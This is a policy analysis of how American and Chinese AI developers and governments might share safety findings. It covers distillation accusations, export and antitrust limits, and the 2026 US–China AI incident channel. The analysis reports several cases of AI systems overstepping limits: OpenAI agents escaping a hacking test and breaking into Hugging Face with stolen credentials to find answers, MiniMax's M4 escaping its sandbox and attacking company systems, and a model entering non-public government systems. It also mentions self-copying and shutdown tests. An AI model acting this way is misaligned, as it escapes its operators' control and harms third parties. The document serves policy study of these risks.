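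Recent conduct is somewhat better than the documents suggest. 刘 reports that in November 2026 OpenAI said it had paused the training of internal models to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. 刘 also doubts whether companies will keep voluntary safety rules when they conflict with commercial interests. That doubt applies equally in both countries.

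Legal requirements may now explain more of the gap between American and Chinese companies than the Seoul commitments do. The institute notes that American companies published and updated their frameworks as deadlines under US and EU rules approached. If China's future AI law included a similar requirement, Chinese companies could publish frameworks quite quickly, whether or not they had signed the Seoul commitments.

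### Promises to tell others about incidents

A framework could directly help an exchange if it committed the company to warning other developers or foreign authorities, but there is little sign that any of the Chinese companies has made such a commitment. Z.ai had no published framework. Coverage of M4 describes who may use the restricted capabilities but does not mention warning anyone about incidents. Accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention assessing risks, reducing them and approving releases, but not notifying outsiders. The evidence on DeepSeek is fairly weak, since a reporter summarising 12 pages could easily leave out a line about notification.

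Western frameworks are not obviously better on this point. The institute recommends that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold, which implies that OpenAI's existing commitments are inadequate. OpenAI shares dangerous findings with its competitors under the FMF's agreement, which is separate from OpenAI's safety framework.

For now, foreign developers mostly learn about dangerous behaviour in Chinese models from published findings. MiniMax published its own, while outside testers published some of the most worrying results about DeepSeek. These include Concordia AI's shutdown test and a 2025 study, described by DIGITIMES, in which the Shanghai AI Lab warned that AI systems might copy themselves to other machines and singled out two DeepSeek models.

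The Seoul text would allow a Chinese signatory to go further without a new international agreement. Z.ai, for example, could write a framework that names foreign developers or safety institutes among its trusted actors and lists the kinds of test results it would send them. Chinese law would mostly allow this, but Z.ai would still need a recipient willing and legally able to deal with it.

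## American obstacles to sharing with Chinese companies

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI made the Seoul commitments, as did Z.ai and MiniMax. But on 6 April 2026 the three American companies announced plans to use the FMF's channel to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington research institute that focuses on national security. They also planned to report publicly on what they found.

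The copying works by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and some open-source licences let anyone distil the licensed model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) covers distillation that breaks a developer's terms of use, often covertly. Distillers often target the step-by-step reasoning a model produces before it answers. Companies usually hide most of this reasoning, so distillers prompt the model to reveal it, then train their own models on it.

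A single company has trouble spotting distillation because each prompt can look ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes resellers that give Chinese developers access to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic traced the activity through IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

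FMF members presumably share the same sort of evidence. If Anthropic notices hundreds of accounts paying the same way and asking variations of one question, Google can search its own records for that pattern.

### The accusations and their figures

Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

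The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told the House of Representatives' committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs.

The US government then made the same accusations. On 23 April, the White House warned of large-scale distillation by actors based mainly in China (Axios, 2026, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*). A State Department cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (TechRadar, *‘Extraction and distillation’*). In July, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

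Three security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made the broadest accusation in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

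The advisory lists many of the models copied, but some of its dates are inconsistent. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after that period, and DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Anthropic's account is still better evidence because the company explains how it identified each developer, though outsiders cannot check its records either.

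### How the Chinese side replied

The Chinese embassy called the April allegations "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral, common technique that American companies also use, sometimes on Chinese models (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. The foreign ministry also rejected the claims but called for more cooperation on AI (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

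In its answer, the commerce ministry mostly defends distillation in general. It does not address the fraudulent accounts, which are the hardest part of Anthropic's case to explain as normal practice.

Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, did answer a specific claim, pointing out that Anthropic released Fable on 1 July and Moonshot released K3 on 15 July, and joking that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness World Record (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). The dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 from scratch on Fable's outputs, but they don't rule out using those outputs in the last stage of training, which can be much shorter. Outside researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence for the K3 claim (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

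Later reporting offers some support for the American side. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason Z.ai had delayed its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. If the source is right, Z.ai had been relying to some extent on the outputs of American models.

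### Possible partners that the FMF treats as threats

The FMF's "threats" category covers unauthorised access to models, and its examples include "potential threat actors". A company that uses fraudulent accounts to reach a model its developer does not offer in China fits that description. Four of the six companies in the September advisory (Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai) signed the AIIA's commitments in 2024. If these four joined an exchange with FMF members, those members would be sending safety findings to companies they were also tracking as attackers.

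FMF members have a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but they also object to it on safety grounds. A distilled model can acquire the original's abilities without the training and filters that make the original refuse dangerous requests. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told Congress that efforts to protect critical infrastructure would fail without a parallel effort against distillation. On this view, a Chinese developer that copies a model's hacking skills and releases the result for download endangers everyone.

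Companies can fight over copying and still warn each other about accidents. FMF members already share jailbreaks while competing fiercely. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and offered professional discussions on AI in the same statement, so it does not seem to regard the dispute as a reason to stop talking.

The safety argument against distillation also gives American companies a reason to send warnings. If K3 did learn from Fable 5, K3 may well have any dangerous ability that Anthropic finds in Fable. Moonshot would need to know what to test for, and Anthropic would benefit if Moonshot fixed the problem. A warning would not require either company to concede anything about how K3 was made.

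Some findings are safer to share than others. An account of how an AI agent deleted a customer's files would do little to help anyone copy a model. But a safety team would treat a technique that makes a model reveal its hidden reasoning as a vulnerability, while a distiller could use it to collect training data. The methods FMF members use to detect distillation are even less suitable for sharing, since the accused companies could use them to avoid being caught.

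Chinese companies may also distrust American ones. The September advisory recommends that American companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the copied outputs less useful. A Chinese developer that knows this has reason to wonder whether an American safety finding is genuine, especially if it can't test the finding itself.

Companies can therefore separate copying from accidents, but probably only for a fairly narrow set of findings. American law determines whether they may send those findings.

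### What an Entity List entry forbids

The Entity List restricts exports to the organisations on it but does not ban contact with them. An American company needs a Commerce Department licence to send them goods, software or technology covered by the Export Administration Regulations. "Technology" here means, roughly, information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and sharing it by email or in conversation can count as an export.

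The Commerce Department added Zhipu (Z.ai) and several of its subsidiaries to the Entity List in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) in March, linking both to China's military modernisation. These listings require a licence for everything subject to US export regulations, including ordinary technology that could go to most other Chinese companies without one. The department refuses applications by default.

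American law makes it much easier for Anthropic to receive findings from Z.ai than to send them. Anthropic staff may meet Z.ai's engineers, listen to them and download the company's public models. If Z.ai emailed Anthropic a jailbreak that worked on both companies' models, the listing would not stop Anthropic from reading the email and repairing Claude. Anthropic would run into legal difficulty if it wanted to reply with an explanation of why the jailbreak worked and how to train a model to resist it. China's own rules also restrict what Z.ai may send.

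BAAI's listing causes a different problem because BAAI belongs to CnAISDA. The listing does not cover CnAISDA's other members, so it would not require an American tester to get a licence to deal with the Shanghai AI Lab. But the tester would need one to send the lab unpublished technology knowing that it would go on to BAAI. A shared CnAISDA mailing list would therefore be legally risky, though direct contact with a member other than BAAI might be fine.

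The AIIA has the same problem on a larger scale. The Commerce Department has listed six of the alliance's first 17 signatories: Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and 360, and later Zhipu. An American company could not simply send an unpublished technical finding to the whole group.

### Published and unpublished findings

Export rules generally don't cover information that someone has made public without limits on further distribution, for example on an open website or at an open conference. Anyone may send such information to Z.ai once it is public. The September advisory is marked for unrestricted sharing, so an American company could legally email it to any of the six companies it accuses.

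When companies share a finding through a confidential channel, that does not count as publication, so the export rules can still apply. Publishing it first would solve the legal problem but would also make the finding available to attackers.

It is often unclear whether an unpublished finding counts as "technology". A method for training a model to resist a jailbreak very likely does, because it concerns how to develop the model. A list of internet addresses that attackers use probably does not. A jailbreak is harder to classify, because it is information about operating a model but is hardly necessary for operating it. A report that a company's agent deleted files by mistake would probably fall outside the definition if it left out how the agent works.

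The regulations separately control some technology for making chemical and biological weapons, and a full transcript of a test for abilities related to these weapons might contain some of it. A developer could reduce this risk by telling the recipient which ability to test for and leaving out the model's answers.

The special controls on technology for hacking tools have exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities to, and exchanging information about cyber incidents with, the people responsible for fixing the problem. These two exceptions make it somewhat easier to warn DeepSeek about a flaw. They help less with Z.ai, because sending technology to a company on the US Entity List requires a licence even if the special controls do not cover that technology.

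The other exception lets companies release certain technology to listed organisations while developing standards intended for publication. American and Chinese engineers, including some from Z.ai, could probably use it to work on a common scale for grading jailbreaks, but not to exchange a collection of working jailbreaks.

The government can impose civil penalties on a company that breaks the rules unintentionally, and wilful violations can lead to prison. A company lawyer who is unsure whether a jailbreak counts as technology will therefore tend to advise against sending it. The guidance that Meserole requested from Congress could remove some of that doubt.

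### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors may exchange information, but the legal risk rises if the information helps them coordinate prices, output or product plans. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. FDD notes that the agencies made an exception for information that could reveal important business details or affect prices.

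Signs of distillation fall closer to that exception than most safety findings do. To show that a group of accounts is copying a model, a company may have to share a lot of user data, and FDD warns that companies could face prosecution if the data also helped them set prices. A jailbreak reveals almost nothing about prices or customers. A test result for an unreleased model is more sensitive because it can reveal what a competitor plans to launch.

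Antitrust law is a bigger obstacle to FMF members sharing information about Chinese companies than to much of what they might share with those companies. The law has no separate rule against exchanging information with a Chinese competitor, so DeepSeek's participation in an exchange of information about jailbreaks would not in itself make the exchange anticompetitive.

Joint action is legally riskier than sharing. If Google learns from Anthropic that a reseller runs fraudulent accounts and then decides for itself to ban the reseller, its legal risk is fairly low. If FMF members agreed to refuse certain customers, a court could treat this as a boycott. In an exchange with Chinese companies, too, each participant should decide for itself how to respond to a warning.

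FDD wants the two agencies to issue new guidance on distillation, and Congress to amend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 so that it explicitly covers AI companies. The Trump administration proposed a government-led centre for sharing information about AI threats in July 2025, but in February 2026 a senior cybersecurity official said there was no timetable for it. These changes would help American companies share information with each other and with their government, but would do little about the export rules, the main legal obstacle to sending findings to Z.ai.

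### Measures on Chinese AI in 2026

The biggest potential change would be adding DeepSeek to the US Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a panel of government departments had approved listing DeepSeek, the memory chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies. The Trump administration has so far delayed the listings to avoid friction with Beijing. If it went ahead, American companies would need a licence to send DeepSeek unpublished technology that they can now mostly send without one.

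Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the United States had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation, and that the executive branch had no comprehensive policy on it. Zhou describes a more piecemeal response that includes technical defences and bans on government purchases. Some experts want the government to do more. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that industry defences are necessary but not enough, partly because the copied models could have military uses.

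Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres abroad. As The Business Times describes it, the rule does not restrict safety findings, but it affects some of the companies that might share them. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. The rule does not forbid Moonshot to warn Anthropic about a flaw, but it gives Moonshot less reason to help.

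### Separating the law from caution

The table shows what American export law allows a company to send if the recipient is a commercial developer and nothing in the finding is classified.

| Finding | To Z.ai (listed) | To DeepSeek (not listed by mid-October 2026) | Why a company might still hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published warning or test method | Allowed | Allowed | Little reason to |
| Plain account of an accident | Probably allowed | Allowed | Embarrassment and political criticism |
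| Unpublished jailbreak | Unclear | Usually allowed | It may reach the Chinese government or help with distillation |
| Unpublished method for repairing a model | Needs a licence | Usually allowed | It helps a competitor |
| Test result with working weapons instructions | Needs a licence if it contains covered technology | May need a licence | Misuse |
| Evidence of distillation | Probably allowed if it contains no technology | Usually allowed | It shows the accused company how it was caught |

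Caution, more than export law, keeps American companies from sharing safety information with Chinese companies that are not on the Entity List. Anthropic, for instance, cites national security for its refusal to sell Claude in China, but it could still send a Chinese developer a safety warning. FMF members are also bound by contract to keep material shared through the forum among themselves. A member could send DeepSeek a jailbreak that its own staff had found, but not one it had received from Microsoft through the FMF.

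The political risk may well be greater than the legal one. An American company that helped DeepSeek repair a model would have to explain this to the US government, which accuses DeepSeek of building its models on stolen capabilities. A warning about an accident that could also hurt Americans would be easier to defend, especially if the company told the government beforehand.

Companies can also reduce the legal uncertainty before sending anything. The Commerce Department gives advisory opinions on export questions, and the Justice Department reviews proposed business conduct under antitrust law. A company could describe one type of finding and one Chinese recipient and ask both departments whether they object.

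## The US–China government channel for AI incidents

Governments can also warn each other about AI incidents, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for this. American officials do not have a company lawyer's worries about export licences or antitrust law, but they can only pass on what they know, and most findings are made inside companies.

### From Beijing in May to New York in September

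In June 2024, before the talks, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (christian.r, 2024) argued for a hotline because the risks from frontier models could be catastrophic.

President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 brought the subject into official talks. China's foreign ministry then announced that the two countries would establish an intergovernmental AI dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described something narrower, a "protocol" to keep powerful models from non-state actors, and expected discussions within four to eight weeks. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposal by Karson and Koh, reports both announcements. But the governments did not formalise the dialogue at that point, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026).

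The signs in early September were not promising. On 7 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson would confirm only that the two sides were in communication about AI (邵 and 冯, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*). The next day, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

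Less than two weeks later, on 20 September, Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how it would work. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, and by the next day Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

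A near miss may have added some urgency. 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a CNN report of 18 September about an American military analyst. That spring, the analyst had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and it wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The commentary notes that the New York talks began two days after CNN's story. Neither government has connected the two, and American officials had been discussing AI risks with China since May, so the story is unlikely to be the main reason for the proposal.

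华尔街见闻 reported that China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, and planned to discuss the follow-up work through the same mechanism. This gives the channel senior sponsors, but either side could also use it as a bargaining chip in tariff disputes.

The two presidents sounded different in public. On 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", adding, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Hours later, standing beside him, Xi spoke of keeping AI "always under human control". In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) sees a gap between the Trump administration's public position and its private diplomacy. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since an alert channel does not restrict what anyone may build.

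The day before, the heads of two FMF members had asked for more. At the UN Security Council, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then adding ways for governments to verify each other's promises, and finally a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with alerts, his last step. OpenAI's Sam Altman called for fast, shared incident reporting.

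### The American and Chinese statements

Xi's state visit ended on 25 September. The White House published its account of the results late that night, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
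| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Trump, who dislikes the word "artificial", introduced "super intelligence" as his administration's new name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to use the new term. The Chinese government evidently still writes "AI", and the Chinese-language text in CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) uses the ordinary Chinese word for artificial intelligence.

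The word "superintelligence" could cause confusion. Researchers generally use it for a future system far more capable than people, and a channel for incidents with such systems would currently have no incidents to handle. The matching statements suggest that both governments mean AI in general, though neither has defined the term for the channel.

In a separate agreement, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum soon on communicating in a crisis. The governments might therefore discuss a military AI failure like the one involving the cargo ship through a different channel from a commercial model's failure, but they have not explained how they would divide incidents between the two.

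On 28 September a foreign reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the new arrangement reflected Washington's approach, which the reporter described as limited to AI safety and warnings between particular parties (full question in Sputnik, *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*, 2026). The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, did not answer directly. According to Xinhua, Guo repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and added that China was willing to keep talking with the United States through the intergovernmental dialogue. China therefore seems to regard the bilateral channel as an addition to its broader diplomacy.

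### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November, summarised in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He said the two sides expected to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. They also expected to set up a direct channel through which either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models. Bessent had proposed the channel seven weeks earlier, and it was still a plan.

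Only the American side has publicly set out this agenda. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not mention testing before release or human authority over important decisions.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US restrictions on Chinese companies' use of computing power abroad took effect the same day.

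On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Eight days later, neither side had explained how this would work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The understanding might have prevented something like the cargo ship episode, but it might also have made no difference, because people approved that operation after mistakenly believing the chatbot.

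Neither government appears to have announced since then that the incident channel is working. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami, which gives officials an obvious target date for getting it working.

### Which incidents, which office and how fast

American officials have described the trigger for an alert in three ways. On 20 September, Bessent referred to AI incidents that could threaten national security. The White House then wrote simply of "SI incidents", and by November Bessent was talking about serious incidents involving a country's own models. The choice of description can change which incidents trigger an alert. Suppose a criminal in Europe downloads a DeepSeek model and uses it to attack American hospitals. This is an AI incident that could threaten national security, and it arguably involves one of China's own models, but the Chinese government may know less about it than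 the Americans do.

An alert threshold based only on damage would miss incidents that do little harm but could be mistaken for an attack. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's system instead, the harm might have been just as small, but officials in Beijing could easily have taken it for American espionage. EconoTimes cites a similar concern from Christopher LaRoche, writing for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that one country could mistake a technical event for an attack if the two lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

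A commentary in 虎嗅网 describes a dispute over who decides whether a threat to national security is serious. Each country could keep quiet about anything embarrassing if it decided for itself, but if the country being notified had a say, it could demand explanations for every suspicious event. According to the commentary, China insists on reciprocity so that the United States does not control the definition of a serious threat.

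It is also unclear who would operate the channel. Bessent leads on the American side, but the Treasury has little obvious expertise in AI failures, and China has not clearly named an office to receive alerts. The only public standard for speed is Bessent's word "promptly". The governments have not announced deadlines for sending or answering alerts, or what the recipient should do next.

### The IAPS proposal

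Karson and Koh wrote their proposal between the May summit and the September agreement. It answers many of these questions, though they call their recommendations provisional. They suggest a light, voluntary mechanism for the two governments to notify each other about urgent AI incidents and exchange technical information.

The channel would handle single events in which an AI system fails, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or compromised. The event must also endanger life or property and require a large, urgent response. Examples include thieves spreading a frontier model's weights worldwide, or a compromised AI system attacking critical infrastructure in several countries. Slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance, would not count. Most near misses and the Medicare intrusion presumably would not count either. The governments would use other channels for attacks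 that one attributes to the other.

**Contents.** Each alert would contain facts about the incident and leave out accusations, intelligence and arguments about AI policy. Karson and Koh want the two countries to agree on a standard form and a common way of classifying incidents, perhaps based on existing schemes such as the OECD's reporting framework. An alert about stolen weights might specify which model was taken, when, and what it can do, without naming a suspect. Karson and Koh divide the channel's use into three tiers, each with its own procedures.

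The State Department could lead the American side of the channel, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with frontier developers. The State Department already runs the American end of a centre for exchanging notices about nuclear risks. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator, or the Cyberspace Administration could lead instead. This arrangement would let technical staff in the two countries talk to each other without first sending every message up to political leaders.

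**Safeguards.** Neither government would have to send an alert or act on one. Civilian agencies would run the channel because governments often suspend military contacts during disputes. The two sides would use it for routine exchanges, so that staff know one another and the procedures before an emergency. They would also recognise it formally and provide for its renewal, which should make it harder to abandon quietly.

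Karson and Koh argue that the channel is feasible mainly because the two governments have similar fears. They cite a US executive order that increased government oversight of frontier models after Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has recently singled out loss of control over technology as a concern. Karson and Koh expect American officials to worry that China will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. But if both governments think they need the channel, neither gains much by making its participation conditional.

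The governments agreed to a channel within months, which supports part of this argument. But they did so under the Treasury secretary and a vice-premier, who also negotiate tariffs. Karson and Koh wanted to keep the channel narrow so that wider disputes would not interfere with it, and placing it in the trade talks makes that harder.

### Regular contact before a crisis

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, emphasises practice over design and argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". It appeared on 25 September, when the summit seemed to have ended without a formal AI agreement. The argument still applies, although the White House announced the dialogue and the channel hours later.

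An official who receives an alert has to decide quickly whether to believe it. That is much easier if the official has dealt with the sender before and both have used the form for smaller matters. Regular exchanges also reveal mundane problems, such as a missing translator or a contact who has changed jobs.

The two governments could practise alerting each other by using incidents that are already public. In July 2026, for example, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Officials on each side could draft the alert they would have sent, then compare what they included, how long it took and whether they would have sent one at all. This would show where their definitions differ without revealing any secrets. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, similarly thinks the two sides could begin by exchanging a small amount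 of technical material that reveals nothing important.

A drawback of regular meetings is that politicians can call them off to show displeasure, as China did when it cancelled military talks with the United States during earlier disputes. They would have less reason to cancel low-level technical calls that attract no publicity than a dialogue attached to presidential summits.

### How a company's finding would enter the channel

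None of the governments' published statements gives the AIIA, CAICT, CnAISDA or the FMF a role. Karson and Koh borrow the FMF's distinctions between sharing, reporting and response but do not give the FMF a task, and all the hosts they suggest are government bodies. They prefer "notification" to "reporting" because reporting suggests a legal duty. Lim and Kok also describe private companies' involvement as missing.

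An American company would probably start with CAISI, which has agreements with major developers to test their models before release. If Anthropic found that its model could help beginners make a biological weapon, it could tell CAISI, whose staff would assess the finding before another department decided whether to alert China. The public plans neither require Anthropic to report the finding nor give it a say in what China is told. Without that say, a company might hesitate to report, because an alert naming its model could also inform its Chinese competitors. The FMF's confidentiality terms may also prevent a company from passing on another member's finding.

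In China, the first step in reporting a finding depends on its type. Reports of serious cybersecurity incidents already go to the Cyberspace Administration. Reports of product flaws go to the industry ministry, which is not one of the hosts Karson and Koh suggest, so it would need an arrangement for passing them on. Near misses and dangerous test results would reach the channel only if a company or testing body volunteered them.

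Karson and Koh admit that both countries' domestic reporting systems are underdeveloped, but think waiting for better ones would take too long. Their argument is reasonable for an incident visible to everyone, such as a widespread cyberattack, but less convincing for a dangerous ability discovered in an unreleased model, because the government may not know there is anything to report.

CAICT is the most plausible of the four bodies for a supporting role. It could use its testing work to assess an American warning and its links to AIIA members to find the right engineers at Chinese companies. CnAISDA represents China to foreign safety institutes, so it seems better suited to the exchange of testing practices that Bessent described. The FMF could help an American agency identify which FMF members need a Chinese warning. A direct exchange between the industry bodies would be separate from the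 government channel.

The governments would also have to pass information back to companies. If Washington warned Beijing about a flaw that affected many models, Chinese officials would decide which companies to tell and when. During the OpenClaw episode, the AIIA promised to pass on warnings to its members, but its notice would come too late if a ministry had held the warning for a week.

### Would either government use it?

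Sceptics' best evidence is the history of US–China hotlines. Chinese officials did not answer calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. A separate defence line requires 48 hours' notice for a call. China did not use that line during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 or the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

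Karson and Koh reply that their channel would be faster and would have technical experts and civilian hosts. This addresses some of the problems with the defence line, but it does less to explain why China would answer in a repeat of 1999, because the hotline that failed then connected the two governments, not their militaries. In both cases, China believed that the United States had wronged it. If an American AI agent damaged a Chinese power grid, officials might again stay silent until they had decided how to respond. A channel would probably work better against a shared threat, such as a criminal group using stolen models, because neither government would first have to set aside a grievance against the other.

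Experts disagree about how much trust the arrangement needs. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that substance would come only after the two countries had built mutual trust. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University, argued that a notification system does not require strategic trust, only that both sides accept that they are vulnerable. Sun is probably right about simple alerts that the recipient can check. A warning that a particular attack is spreading gives Chinese engineers something to look for in their own systems, even if they do not trust the sender. Chen's view fits claims that only the sender can verify. These include assurances that an AI agent acted by mistake, which are the messages most needed to prevent an incident from escalating.

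Both governments also have reasons, sometimes strong ones, to conceal incidents. In the cargo ship case, notifying Beijing would have meant American officials admitting that their forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. Instead, the news came out in the press months later. Chinese officials would find it similarly hard to admit that a leading company had lost control of a model, and companies in both countries have reason to hide incidents from investors and customers. A voluntary notification system does not remove these incentives, and a compulsory one would be nearly impossible to enforce between rivals.

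A government has less reason to conceal an incident that the other side is likely to discover anyway. If a dangerous model has escaped onto computers around the world, an early warning lets the government explain what happened before others guess, and it needs help to contain the model. Governments will therefore probably use the channel mainly for incidents already spreading across borders. They are much less likely to use it for the near misses and test results that FMF members have arranged to share with one another.

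Another difficulty is that alerts can contain useful intelligence. The recipient of an alert about a model's new hacking ability learns what a rival can now do, and may learn from the technical details how the sender discovered it. American officials who accuse Chinese companies of copying models will worry about giving those companies useful clues, and Chinese officials may suspect that American requests for detail are attempts to gather intelligence. Karson and Koh try to reduce this risk by limiting alerts to facts about the incident and excluding intelligence exchange. But this limit is hard to apply, because recipients may need some sensitive details to know what to fix. The sender could describe the signs of an attack and the affected software while withholding the working attack code. That would often be enough for defenders to act, but it would not work if the sensitive fact were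 the ability itself.

Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, considers the mechanism an easily achievable way to build confidence. But he doubits that it would do much to reduce competition, and questions whether the governments would use it effectively. Karson and Koh favour a channel partly because it would require little of either government, but this also makes agreeing to one weak evidence that either government intends to use it.

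## Tracing two findings through the possible routes

The government channel will probably carry few near misses or test results, so developers need other ways to learn about them. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. In December, the Chinese company MiniMax reported that its M4 model could break out of a test environment and attack the company's own systems. Any company that tests capable agents could have the same problem, so developers in each country have reason to study the other country's finding.

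### What happened in each case

MiniMax observed the behaviour during benchmark tests and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks). According to Ma, M4 combined several security flaws to escape its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), gain more control over an outside machine and attack MiniMax's infrastructure. The company then strengthened its defences. M4 also found and repaired many serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source code.

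According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were taking a hacking test before release when they guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. They broke out of the test environment, then used stolen credentials and further flaws to enter part of the systems that run Hugging Face.

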